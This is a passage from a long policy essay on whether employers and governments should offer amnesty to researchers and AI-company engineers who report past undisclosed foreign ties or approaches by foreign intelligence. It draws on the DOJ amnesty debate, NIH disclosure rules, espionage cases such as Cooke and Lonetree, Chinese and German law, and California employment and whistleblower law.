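The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB, 2021) endorsed the plan on 1 February. It argued that an amnesty would let worried scientists correct honest mistakes while helping law enforcement find "genuine bad actors." It also named four scientists whose charges prosecutors had dropped, and said the accusations alone had damaged their research. The society represented people who would benefit from an amnesty, but the FBI would also benefit if its agents had fewer trivial cases.

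On 5 May, eight Republican senators wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland opposing the amnesty, which they believed would begin within weeks. Senator Rubio's office (2021) published the letter. The other signatories were John Cornyn, Tom Cotton, Susan Collins, Ben Sasse, Rob Portman, Todd Young and Charles Grassley. They made several arguments:

- Congress had just passed laws to limit foreign influence in universities, yet the department had not consulted it.
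- The department had not properly consulted the inspectors general, the officials who investigate grant fraud at agencies such as NIH.
- An amnesty could affect criminal cases already under way.
- It would send the wrong signal to researchers who were thinking of stealing research or hiding foreign ties.
- It would reward people who had broken federal law to steal research that taxpayers had funded.

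The complaint about consultation was reasonable, because inspectors general would have known which omissions had concealed real fraud, and agencies would have had to decide what to do with the scientists who came forward. The concern about pending cases also had some merit, because a professor on trial for an undisclosed grant could ask why a colleague with the same grant had gone free.

The argument about signals is that forgiveness encourages further offenses. It is strongest against an amnesty that people expect the government to repeat. A single offer covering only conduct before a fixed date would give a researcher planning a new deception much less hope of forgiveness, though some might still gamble on a second offer.

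The argument about theft is weaker because, as Ambrose notes, most prosecutions of academics did not allege theft or espionage. An amnesty for undisclosed funding could exclude both crimes. The letter also cited the charges against Chen, which collapsed eight months later because he had not been required to disclose the ties. A press release from Portman's side of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Portman, Rubio & Colleagues Oppose Proposed DOJ Amnesty Program for Researchers*, went further and described the beneficiaries as people who had "knowingly defrauded American taxpayers." Some probably had, but the description leaves out scientists who had misunderstood a form.

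The senators had some political leverage. The Washington Times (2021), citing Senate sources, reported that concern about the amnesty threatened Republican support for a bill that would give the National Science Foundation $100 billion over five years. Three of the eight senators co-sponsored the bill. The department declined to discuss the letter with reporters.

The Justice Department did not adopt the draft amnesty. In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative and announced a policy more limited than the amnesty. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that if people voluntarily corrected important omissions and resolved any related inquiry by the funding agency, "this will counsel against a criminal prosecution." He did not mention the draft amnesty, so it is unclear whether the department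 dropped it because of the senators' letter.

Olsen's policy resembles the discretionary leniency that attracted few cartel members before 1993. A prosecutor would count a voluntary correction in the scientist's favor but could still bring charges. The scientist would also have to settle with the funding agency first, with no assurance of keeping the grant or the job. The policy did little for scientists already facing trial, because Olsen said he was comfortable with the pending cases. Its advantages were that it had no closing date and that prosecutors could still pursue someone who confessed to a minor omission to hide a serious one.

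### Correcting old disclosures since 2022

The month before Olsen's speech, the White House published guidance for agencies on carrying out NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum on research security. It told them to provide simple procedures, with clear time limits, to encourage people to correct past omissions, according to a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The guidance also told agencies to consider factors including the scientist's intent, the harm done, any pattern of violations and the timing of the disclosure when deciding on a penalty.

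The National Science and Technology Council's *Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33)* (2022) also warned agencies against applying new rules retroactively in ways that would needlessly harm researchers. This matters to scientists who accepted foreign posts when universities encouraged such posts. But the guidance states that it creates no rights and does not bind any agency, so a scientist who corrected a form and was punished anyway could not rely on it as Stolt-Nielsen relied on its signed agreement.

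Since 25 January 2022, NIH has required leading scientists on its grants to notify it immediately of any support they had not previously disclosed, and to certify personally that their disclosures are complete (The Cancer Letter, *To combat IP theft, NIH strengthens disclosure requirements for grant recipients*, 2022). The support they must list includes consulting agreements that involve research. The duty to correct gives scientists a reason to come forward, but it does not limit the consequences if they do.

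NIH has been clearer about which ties it considers disqualifying. In August 2024 it published a decision matrix showing when it will contact an institution and when it will require steps to reduce a risk. Valdez told Congress that only active participation in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program," a category Congress defined in 2022, is automatically disqualifying. Other foreign ties may prompt questions or safeguards. A scientist who left such a program years ago is therefore in a better position than one who is still in it, and an AI company could likewise distinguish an old grant from a current one.

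NIH's requirements became stricter in 2026. It adopted the government's common disclosure forms for applications due from 25 January and began rejecting applications that did not use them on 8 May, according to MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures*. NIH (2026) announced that, for applications due from 25 May, leading scientists must also certify that they have recently completed research security training. In June, NIH reminded researchers to disclose significant foreign parts of a project throughout the life of a grant, according to Neely's (2026) *NIH Reminds Researchers of Foreign Component Disclosure Requirements*.

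Clearer forms should prevent disputes like Chen's over what the agency had asked for, but they also make a false answer easier to prosecute. Each signer acknowledges personal liability under several fraud statutes, and Bell points out that agencies and universities now collect disclosures before awarding a grant, which removes the timing arguments that helped Hu and Tao. A scientist who comes forward in 2026 may have to admit that a form they signed after training was false.

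Detection may be improving too. WilmerHale (2025) reported in November on new investigations of universities under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. Investigators appeared to be finding cases by searching for journal articles that acknowledged federal grants and had possible co-authors in China. A scientist whose undisclosed tie appears in a published paper therefore has more reason to correct the record before investigators read it. The risk of triple damages also gives the university more reason to put its own defense first, so the scientist may need a lawyer who does not work for the university.

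## People who had already complied in part

Most of the scientists NIH investigated had hidden a job, a grant or a company. An engineer who has answered a foreign client's questions must admit having already done part of what a foreign state wanted, which is harder. Recruiters often begin with easy paid tasks, so many of the people who could report them have something to confess. Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) says Russian services advertise on the messaging app Telegram, offering people money to gather information. It expects that people who accept will probably be drawn into sabotage later.

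Partial compliance covers very different conduct. Before reporting, an employee may have:

1. accepted a gift, trip or fee and given nothing in return;
2. passed on information that anyone could find;
3. described internal matters of little value on their own, such as which team works on what;
4. given away protected information without knowing who wanted it;
5. given away protected information because of a threat;
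6. sold or volunteered protected information, knowing that it would go to a foreign state.

People further down this list are generally more to blame, but they may not have done more harm. A deceived engineer who explains how an unreleased model works could do more damage than a corrupt one who sells an old slide deck.

### Two researchers whom China spared

In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security publicized a case much like the invented engineer's. *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, relies entirely on the ministry's account. A researcher surnamed Zhang worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China, then took a postdoctoral post abroad. A man called Bu, who claimed to work for an investment consultancy, courted him there with dinners, gifts and trips.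 Bu offered him well-paid consulting on academic topics, and Zhang signed a contract.

When Bu learned that Zhang was joining a Chinese defense institute, he introduced a colleague called Mai. Their questions moved from academic topics to Zhang's earlier research and then to classified projects. Zhang gave them some internal information from his doctoral years, out of friendship and because he had signed the contract. After he returned to China, they asked about progress on the core components of a piece of equipment. He changed the subject and began to suspect them. He stopped cooperating, and they eventually gave up. He told his employer about the arrangement only later, during a routine one-to-one meeting. His employer passed the lead to the ministry, which says it confirmed that both men worked for a foreign intelligence service.

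The ministry said it took no legal action because Zhang had reported the matter voluntarily, had not known who the men were while he was abroad, had cut off contact once he grew suspicious, and had caused no serious harm with what he disclosed. Nobody outside the ministry has confirmed this, and the ministry wants other people to come forward. The report also doesn't mention whether Zhang kept his job or his access. But a worried reader can see from it that someone who took money, gave away internal information and reported late still escaped punishment. The routine meeting may also have helped, since it let Zhang speak without going to a security office.

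In an earlier case, foreign officers interrogated a scholar surnamed Li during a research trip and threatened him with life imprisonment, according to Global Times' *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage* (2024), which also relies on the ministry. He signed a "voluntary" cooperation agreement and gave them internal research information. They told him to keep supplying intelligence after he went home, and said they would report him to the Chinese authorities if he refused. Li reported himself instead, and the ministry says it cleared him of liability and protected him in his later work.

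### Christopher Cooke

Second Lieutenant Christopher Cooke was deputy commander of a Titan II missile silo in Kansas, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Officer facing spy charge is ruled to have immunity* (1982). He did not come forward on his own. The Air Force already suspected him of making unauthorized visits to the Soviet embassy in Washington when its investigators took him into custody on 5 May 1981.

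*Cooke v. Orser* (1982), a decision of the United States Court of Military Appeals, recounts what followed. Cooke's command, the Strategic Air Command, urgently wanted to know what he had given away, so investigators questioned him for about four days without advising him of his rights. They assured him, without the command's authority, that the purpose was not to prosecute him. On 7 May he signed a 17-page statement that largely cleared him.

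On 9 May Cooke refused a lie-detector test and was given a military lawyer, who asked for any deal to be put in writing. The command's chief lawyer, Brigadier General Claude Teagarden, would not authorize a written agreement. But he sent word by telephone that if Cooke disclosed everything and passed the test, the Air Force would discharge him and not prosecute. Cooke began to talk that evening. He signed a fuller statement on 17 May, and by 22 May the examiners had concluded that he was telling the truth. The command then announced that it would prosecute. Its first reason was that it thought he had failed the test, but it later said the deal covered only his original statement.

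The trial judge, David Orser, found that Teagarden had made the promise, whatever he meant by it, and that Cooke had relied on it. But the head of the command, General Richard Ellis, had never authorized it. Orser therefore let the case go ahead but indicated that he would exclude the confession from evidence.

The appeals court stopped the prosecution by two votes to one, holding that the command had denied Cooke due process, the basic fairness that the Constitution requires of the government. Teagarden was the command's legal spokesman, so Cooke could reasonably rely on him. A suspect, the court wrote, "need not gamble on the integrity of prosecutorial authorities." From 11 May both generals' headquarters had notice that the investigators believed the deal was wider, yet nobody corrected them while Cooke kept talking.

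The court could take away the command's power to court-martial Cooke, but excluding his confession would not have repaired the damage. The confession was already inadmissible because the investigators had not advised him of his rights, so excluding it would not have penalized the command for breaking its promise. The command also could not give back the information it had obtained.

The judges differed about how far the promise went. Chief Judge Everett of the United States Court of Military Appeals thought the military's own rules on immunity were enough to decide the case for Cooke. Another judge on that court argued that Ellis had meant only to overlook the embassy visits, if Cooke had made them out of academic interest. One sentence in a written agreement could have settled that point. The court enforced the promise even though Cooke had reportedly revealed so much that the Air Force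 had to change targets and codes for its Titan missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer*.

### Clayton Lonetree

Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who guarded the American embassy in Moscow, began a romance with a Soviet agent he had met in a subway station. He later passed information to another Soviet agent and stayed in contact after the Marines transferred him to Vienna. On 14 December 1986, before anyone had accused him of anything, he approached an American intelligence officer at the Vienna embassy and said he had become "deeply involved" with Soviet agents.

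A second officer, known in court as Little John, told Lonetree that what he said would stay confidential, but also told him repeatedly that someone else would decide about criminal charges. The two officers gave the information to naval investigators, who took over on 24 December. A court-martial sentenced Lonetree to 30 years, which the Marines cut to 25 because he had helped assess the damage. The U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review's *United States v. Lonetree* lists embassy floor plans and the names, addresses and photographs of covert American agents among the things he had given away.

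Lonetree argued that the false promise of confidentiality had made his confession involuntary. The United States Court of Military Appeals disagreed in *United States v. Lonetree* (1992). It held that under military law, a promise can make a confession involuntary only if it comes from a superior or someone acting in law enforcement. The intelligence officers were neither, and they had not tried to detain him.

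Cooke escaped a court-martial even though investigators had caught him, while Lonetree came forward voluntarily and went to prison. The legal difference was that the prosecuting side had promised not to prosecute Cooke, whereas Lonetree had a promise of confidentiality from people with no say over charges.

Bad legal advice may also have lengthened Lonetree's sentence. His military lawyer thought a plea deal should start from 5 to 10 years, but Lonetree said his civilian lawyers had assured him he would win at trial. The appeals court set aside the ruling on his sentence and ordered a further hearing. He left prison in 1996 after nine years, according to ClearanceJobs' *The honeytrap that ensnared one marine in a sexpionage case* (2022). His case is therefore poor evidence of what every volunteer should expect, although a frightened guard at another embassy would probably have noticed only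 the original 30-year sentence.

### Immunity, forbearance and duress

An employer that keeps someone on after a confession is showing forbearance: it chooses not to use its power to punish. Immunity comes from the state, and it may bar prosecution for an offense altogether or only stop prosecutors from using what the person said. Orser would have given Cooke roughly the second kind, but the appeals court barred his prosecution altogether.

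A private security manager cannot grant either kind, and prosecutors may be able to use what an engineer admits while relying on the manager's promise. The judges in Lonetree's case cited a civilian ruling about a speaker who had relied on a promise of confidentiality. That ruling found the statement voluntary because the person who made the promise was not in law enforcement. A court might rule differently if investigators were directing the manager's questions.

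The manager should explain this before the engineer describes anything that may be a crime. A lawyer can then ask the prosecutor for written immunity before the engineer discloses anything. Cooke's lawyer asked for written immunity but didn't get it, so Cooke spent nine months fighting over a telephone call.

Duress is a defense for people who commit a crime because someone has threatened them. American courts generally require a reasonable fear of imminent death or serious injury, and no reasonable way to avoid it, such as going to the police. Many also accept a threat against a close relative. A threat to reveal an affair or ruin a career does not qualify.

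The invented engineer would struggle to meet this test. The client's remark that he hopes the engineer's parent is keeping well is frightening, but it mentions no deadline or injury, and the engineer has time to call the FBI. The engineer could truthfully reply that the FBI cannot protect someone in another country. That might persuade a court that there was no safe alternative, but it would not make the danger imminent. Li, alone in a room with officers who would not guarantee his safety, would have had a better claim.

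An employer can be more generous than a court by accepting that someone was terrified and chose badly, even where the threat was too vague for a legal defense. It can also give credit for past coercion while the threat continues, whereas clearance officials applying SEAD 4 wait until the threat is over.

### What national laws forgive

China's China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023)

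 gives the official English text of the rule under which the ministry cleared Li. Article 55 covers people whom someone has coerced or induced, while abroad, into joining a spy organization and acting against China's security. They may escape liability if they confess in time and show repentance. They can confess to a Chinese embassy or, once in China, to the security authorities directly or through their employer. Anyone else who commits espionage and surrenders may receive a lighter punishment or none.

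The German criminal code, in the 2024 English text hosted by the legal database juris, is more lenient toward people whom a foreign power forced to work for it. Sections 98 and 99 punish working as a foreign agent, or offering to, with up to five years in prison in ordinary cases. A court may reduce or waive the penalty for an agent who voluntarily stops and tells the authorities what they know. An agent who was forced into the work faces no penalty in an ordinary case, provided they stop and disclose immediately.

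| Rule | What the person must not have done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China, coerced or induced abroad | Delayed the confession; the article sets no limit on what they gave away | Possible exemption |
| China, anyone who surrenders | The article names no excluded conduct | Possible reduction or exemption |
| Germany, willing agent | Betrayed a state secret at the risk of serious harm to external security, or obtained one in order to betray it | Possible reduction or waiver |
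| Germany, forced agent | The same, or delayed the disclosure | No penalty in an ordinary case |

China's rule covers people who have done almost anything, but officials decide every outcome. Germany's rule is narrower, but it guarantees the outcome for a forced agent who qualifies, much as the 1993 American cartel policy did for the first company to report. The hypothetical engineer might not qualify as a forced agent, because the engineer took the consulting work willingly and was threatened only later. The requirement to report "immediately" is also hard to meet for someone who is afraid for a parent.

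Two other Chinese provisions are relevant to an employer. Under Article 64, the state confiscates whatever a person or their relatives gained from espionage, which fits the economists' advice to take back the fee even when forgiving the person. Under Article 46, people endangered by helping a counterespionage investigation can ask for protection for themselves and their close relatives, though an American company could offer little protection to an employee's parent abroad.

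Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) urges residents already involved with Russian or Belarusian intelligence, including those who feel their situation is hopeless, to contact it and use the amnesty provisions in Lithuanian law. The VSD doesn't explain in its appeal how much someone can have done and still qualify, so a person with a serious act to confess would need legal advice before responding.

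### Possible lines, applied to the engineer

A company could use several tests to decide whom to protect. The hypothetical engineer passes all of them at the first offer. The table starts at that point and adds a last step, in which the engineer gives in to the threat and sends a protected file. Throughout the table, the company has not yet asked any questions.

| The promise covers people who... | After two paid answers | After the question about the model | After the remark about the parent | After sending the file |
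|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not knowingly help a foreign state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| took no money | No | No | No | No |
| gave away nothing protected | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| caused no serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody knows yet |
| reported within 30 days of the first payment | If quick | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| reported before the company asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The payment test excludes the engineer before any secret has gone, and it would also have excluded Zhang.

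It is reasonable to weigh harm afterwards, as the Chinese ministry did, but harm is a poor condition for a promise of amnesty. The damage from a file depends on what the foreign state already knew and what it does next, and the engineer cannot find out either before deciding whether to report.

What an employee knew is the closest measure of blame. But this is hard to prove, and a test based only on what the engineer actually knew would favor people who avoid asking awkward questions. The engineer never asked why the fee came from a stranger's account. A company could ask whether a colleague with the same training would have become suspicious, provided it remembers that a fake consultancy looks far more obvious after the security team has exposed it. Excluding all intentional conduct, as aviation programs do, would be too broad.

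Staff can most easily judge whether an amnesty covers them if it depends on the kind of information they disclosed, especially if the company marks what it protects. Unmarked facts, such as the name of the person who leads a project, are harder to classify. The amnesty could cover employees who disclosed such facts unless they knew that a foreign state wanted the information.

A disclosure deadline works better if it starts from an event the engineer can recognize as a warning. The first payment looked like ordinary consulting income, but the question about the unreleased model was clearly suspicious. Zhang would have missed a short deadline starting from either event, yet his report still exposed two intelligence officers, if the ministry's account is right.

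Reporting before the company asks is a useful condition for amnesty alongside the others, but if it were the only one, amnesty would protect someone who had knowingly sold model weights for a year.

### How generous the line should be

A recruiter can exploit a strict rule against passing on information in the same way as a ban on accepting money, by getting the employee to break it early. The employee then has less to lose by passing on more than by reporting the first breach. A more generous rule lets employees still come forward, and those who have gone furthest often know the most. Cooke's confession gave the Air Force a verified account of what it had lost. The appeals court noted that Lonetree's crimes came to light only because he disclosed them, and a long sentence gives the next guard in his position a reason to keep quiet.

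The first argument for strictness is that a leak can hurt other people. Lonetree exposed covert agents who had no part in his decision to confess or in any bargain over his punishment. An AI company cannot recall a copy of its weights once a foreign state has it, so preventing the first serious leak matters more than learning about it afterwards. Someone tempted to sell a file may be more willing to do so if they can safely confess later, and a foreign service could use a partial confession to win the company's trust. Colleagues who refused money or reported a threat at once may also resent it if someone who gave in is treated the same way.

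These arguments conflict most when an engineer has sent a protected file under threat. They conflict much less when the engineer has only used public sources to answer two questions for pay, because the harm is slight and an early report could prevent the file from ever being sent. A company can therefore offer a generous amnesty for undeclared work, fees and unwitting disclosures, exclude knowing sales, and remove an employee's access whenever the danger requires it.

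If a company cannot responsibly promise continued employment to the engineer who sent the file, it could still promise a lawyer, help in contacting the authorities about the parent, and a hearing before any dismissal. It could also commit to counting the threat and the voluntary report in the engineer's favor. These commitments are much less than amnesty, but they give someone who has already complied in part a reason to report before the client asks for another file.

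## Whether an at-will employer can bind itself

An AI company could promise an engineer a lawyer, a hearing and continued pay, then withdraw all three once it has the engineer's information. State employment law mainly determines whether a court would stop it. California's matters most because, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes, most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there.

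California presumes that a job with no fixed term is at-will, meaning either side may end it at any time for any lawful reason or none. The California Supreme Court's *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000) describes this presumption as strong, but the two sides can agree to change it. They can limit the grounds or procedure for dismissal, and restrict the employer more in some situations than in others.

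A company could give up the right to dismiss people over foreign contacts they have reported and otherwise keep at-will employment. But if it can still dismiss people for no reason, it could dismiss someone over a report without mentioning the report. A stronger promise would require good cause for dismissing anyone within, say, two years of their report. California courts take good cause to mean a fair and honest reason that is not trivial or a pretext, so the company would have to give a reason and defend it.

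### Contracts and company policies

An employer can bind itself most safely with a signed agreement stating that it overrides the at-will clause in the engineer's offer letter. Brook Dore signed a letter that called his job at-will and said either side could end it "at any time." He argued that this left open whether the employer needed a reason. According to Proskauer's *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide, Inc., 39 Cal. 4th 384 (2006)* (2006), the California Supreme Court found the wording unambiguous and ruled for the employer. An engineer who has signed a similar letter would have trouble relying on a security manager's friendly assurances.

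Employers can also bind themselves without a signed promise. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Daniel Foley lost his job in 1983 after telling his employer, Interactive Data, that his new supervisor was under investigation for embezzlement. The California Supreme Court's *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988) let him argue that the company had broken an implied contract, which a court infers from how the two sides behaved. Relevant evidence includes the employer's policies and assurances, the employee's length of service and industry customs.

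John Guz made a similar argument after Bechtel, an engineering company, closed his unit and laid him off. He had worked there for more than 20 years. The California Supreme Court decided that long service and good reviews did not by themselves create a right to keep his job. But it found that Bechtel's written personnel policies might be binding, even though one said Bechtel could dismiss employees at its option.

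In that case, an executive testified that Bechtel dismissed people only for good reason or for lack of work, but this gave Guz no rights because there was no evidence that staff knew of any such practice. A security team's unpublished habit of leniency would probably give an engineer no rights either. Bechtel was also free to close Guz's unit, even if dissatisfaction with the unit's work influenced the closure. An AI company could likewise keep a promise not to dismiss an engineer for reporting and still close the engineer's project. Guz also could not use the general duty of good faith in contracts to gain protections that Bechtel had never agreed to.

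An employer's promise can cover penalties short of dismissal. In *Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co* (1995), demoted employees relied on a policy against discipline without good cause, and the California Supreme Court accepted that such a policy could become part of their contracts. A company could therefore make an enforceable promise about pay, grade or the procedure for removing access. The usual remedy for breaking it would be money for what the employee lost, which would not restore a place on a finished project.

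### Withdrawing a promise

In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers reassignment and retraining if their jobs disappeared. The policy would last as long as no change materially affected the company's business plan. Pacific Bell assured managers that this condition was "not intended to be an 'easy out' for the company." In October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April to gain flexibility. When some managers sued, it chose not to argue that such a change had occurred.

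In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court upheld the company's withdrawal of its job-security policy by four votes to three. It held that an employer may end such a policy, if its length is indefinite, after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without interfering with vested benefits, which are those employees have already earned, such as a pension. The majority thought the condition about the business plan was too vague to give the policy a definite length. Chief Justice Ronald George objected that an employer could now drop a promise of security in a downturn, when employees would most need it. Most other states that had considered the question agreed with the majority, though a few, including Arizona, required employees' consent.

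A disclosure promise still has some force under the ruling. Pacific Bell had to follow its policy until it properly ended the policy, so an AI company could not ignore its own rule while the rule was in force. The managers had accepted Pacific Bell's offer by continuing to work, whereas an engineer who has revealed a secret consultancy has done the specific thing the company asked for. That gives the engineer a better argument that the company cannot change the terms afterwards, though *Asmus* does not settle that question.

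A company could remove most of the doubt by adding two sentences to its policy. The first would state that the rules in force on the day of a report continue to govern it, as they do for cartel members who apply for leniency. The second would keep the promise in place until a named date, such as the end of 2029. *Asmus* concerned a policy of indefinite length, so a promise with a fixed end date should be harder for the company to withdraw early.

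An engineer without a contract could argue that they reasonably relied on the promise and suffered for it. California courts can enforce a clear promise on that basis. Admitting to a secret because a written policy invited it is a good example of reliance. But "we support people who come forward" is probably too vague to enforce.

Fraud is harder to prove. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court allowed an employee to sue over false promises that had persuaded him to take a job. An employee bringing such a claim must prove that the employer did not intend to keep the promise when it was made. In cases of time inconsistency, managers were usually sincere and later changed their minds, so most broken disclosure promises would not be fraud.

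### Laws that protect people who report

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, whether to the government, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some AI staff since January 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover many more people, but Congress has not passed it.

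| Law | Who it covers | What the report must concern | Whether it covers a foreign approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A suspected violation of law, not limited to the employer's own | Probably, if the outsider is trying to obtain trade secrets; doubtful for a friendly stranger or a vague job offer |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific, substantial danger from the developer's activities that could cause a catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 itself | Usually not |
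| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI, a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to deal with a serious danger | Probably, if the approach exposed a lapse; less clear if the employee simply refused |

Like an ordinary non-retaliation policy, these laws would not excuse what the employee admits. If the company dismissed the hypothetical engineer for the undeclared consultancy, the engineer would first have to show under section 1102.5 that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. It might succeed if it had already dismissed others for undeclared work, even though it learned about the consultancy only from the report.

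The engineer could also claim that the dismissal violated public policy. Foley's public-policy claim failed because his report served his employer's private interest rather than the public's. In *American Computer Corp. v. Superior Court (Miletic)* (1989), the California Court of Appeal applied the same limit to a man who said his company had fired him partly for questioning its officers about suspected embezzlement. The engineer could reply that a foreign state's theft of an advanced model threatens the whole country. The company could answer that the report had mainly protected its trade secrets.

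The federal bill would be more generous in some ways. It would protect reports made inside the company, offer reinstatement and double back pay, and bar employers from removing these rights by contract. It would also forbid suspending someone because of a protected report. A security team that cut off an engineer's access after a disclosure would have to show that it was responding to the danger rather than to the report, which is hard when the report is the only evidence of the danger.

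The bill's prospects are uncertain. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. California's protections may change too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes another federal bill that would replace state frontier AI safety laws, so a company should not rely on SB 53 to fill gaps in its own promise.

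### Promises made only to foreign nationals

A company would take a legal risk if it limited its promise to foreign staff on the grounds that employees with relatives abroad are often immigrants. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, forbids treating employees differently because of their national origin. A separate immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship when they hire or fire. It protects American citizens, refugees and some permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas.

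Suppose an American engineer and an Indian engineer take fees from the same fake consultancy and both report it. If the company's promise protects only the Indian engineer's job, the American has a plausible claim of citizenship discrimination. If the company removes access only from employees who report and were born in China, those employees may have a claim based on national origin. A promise limited to foreign nationals would also leave out a naturalized American whose parent still lives in China, though the parent may be in as much danger.

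Title VII has a national security exception. It applies when a job, or access to the place where the work is done, is subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order, and the person has not met it. A classified project could qualify, but a company's own worries about its commercial models would not be enough.

The safer course is to offer everyone the same terms and base decisions about access on the contact, the payment or the threat. Export rules for military technology already contain a model. Under one provision, according to Just Security, nationality alone does not bar someone from access, and companies can instead screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.

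### What the government can take away

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to release them to any foreign national. This included releases inside the United States, which the law treats as deemed exports. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

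The foreign employees who lost access had not been accused of anything, and no promise by Anthropic could have prevented the loss. The risk remains because the settlement covered only those two models. Just Security cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

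Even a narrower rule could interrupt someone's work for a long time, because an employee who needs a license must stay away from the controlled technology until the government decides on the application. Each application covers only one employee. Some license exceptions help nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

An engineer who reported a threat on 11 June and lost access on 13 June could easily have thought the two were connected, and so could their colleagues. A company can reduce this confusion by promising to tell employees who report threats, in writing, whether a loss of access was the government's decision or the company's.

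Immigration law creates a shorter deadline. After dismissal, a worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled professionals, has at most 60 days to find another legal basis to stay in the United States, and less if their authorized stay ends sooner. A new employer can file a petition for them, but 60 days is little time to find one while under suspicion. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a federal investigation into a Boeing whistleblower's complaint that took nearly four years. If a visa holder's case took that long, they could win it years after having to leave the country.

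The company controls when the 60 days begin. It can keep the engineer employed and paid until its review ends and promise notice before any dismissal. Reassignment needs more care because substantially different duties can require a new immigration filing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff also judge a promise by how the company has used its legal power before. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage. The company later removed the agreements that other departing employees had felt pressured to sign to keep their equity.

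Employees had reason to think the vested equity was already theirs. An engineer who remembers the dispute may look for similar conditions in a promise that pay and vesting will continue after a report. That July, OpenAI employees also filed a complaint under federal securities law, alleging that the company required its consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues, who favor stronger whistleblower laws, note that OpenAI has since said it does not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement. They question how many employees know, understand and trust that position.

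OpenAI's reversal also shows that concern for its reputation can restrain a company when a dispute becomes public. Kokotajlo could describe his agreement to journalists. An engineer with a parent under threat might be unable to explain a broken promise without putting the parent in more danger, so the company would face much less pressure. The OpenAI dispute helps explain why staff might doubt a company's promise, but it concerned criticism of the company rather than foreign contacts, and there are no figures showing how it changed employees' trust.

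### Penalties that are hard to prove

A company can keep an engineer in the same job, on the same pay, and still punish them by assigning dull projects, delaying promotion or never fully restoring their access. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, expected reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." A single comment cannot show how common this fear is, but a disclosure promise that covers only dismissal would not address it.

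Retaliation can be hard to prove even when an employee is fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. A slower promotion usually leaves even less evidence, because managers can attribute it to the quality of someone's work or the needs of a project.

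Statistics help only when many people have reported. Suppose 20% of engineers at a certain grade get promoted each year, and five engineers at that grade report foreign contacts. If the company treats them like everyone else, there is about a 33% chance that none of the five will be promoted that year. With 14 such engineers, the chance falls to about 4%, but a company may not receive that many comparable reports even over several years.

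A better way to protect the individual is to record their projects, access and expected promotion date when they report. A reviewer outside their management chain could compare that record with the employee's situation six and twelve months later. This would take little time, though the reviewer would need enough technical knowledge to recognize an assignment that has an impressive title but little real work.

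### Ways to bind the company

The main objection to binding a company is that security staff may need to act quickly on information they cannot share. The FBI might warn them, for example, that the people behind a fake consultancy have threatened other engineers into stealing files. If a contract required the company to preserve the reporting employee's access, the company could be exposing model weights to someone who was honest but under unbearable pressure. The company should therefore bind itself most firmly on money and procedure, where a mistake does less harm.

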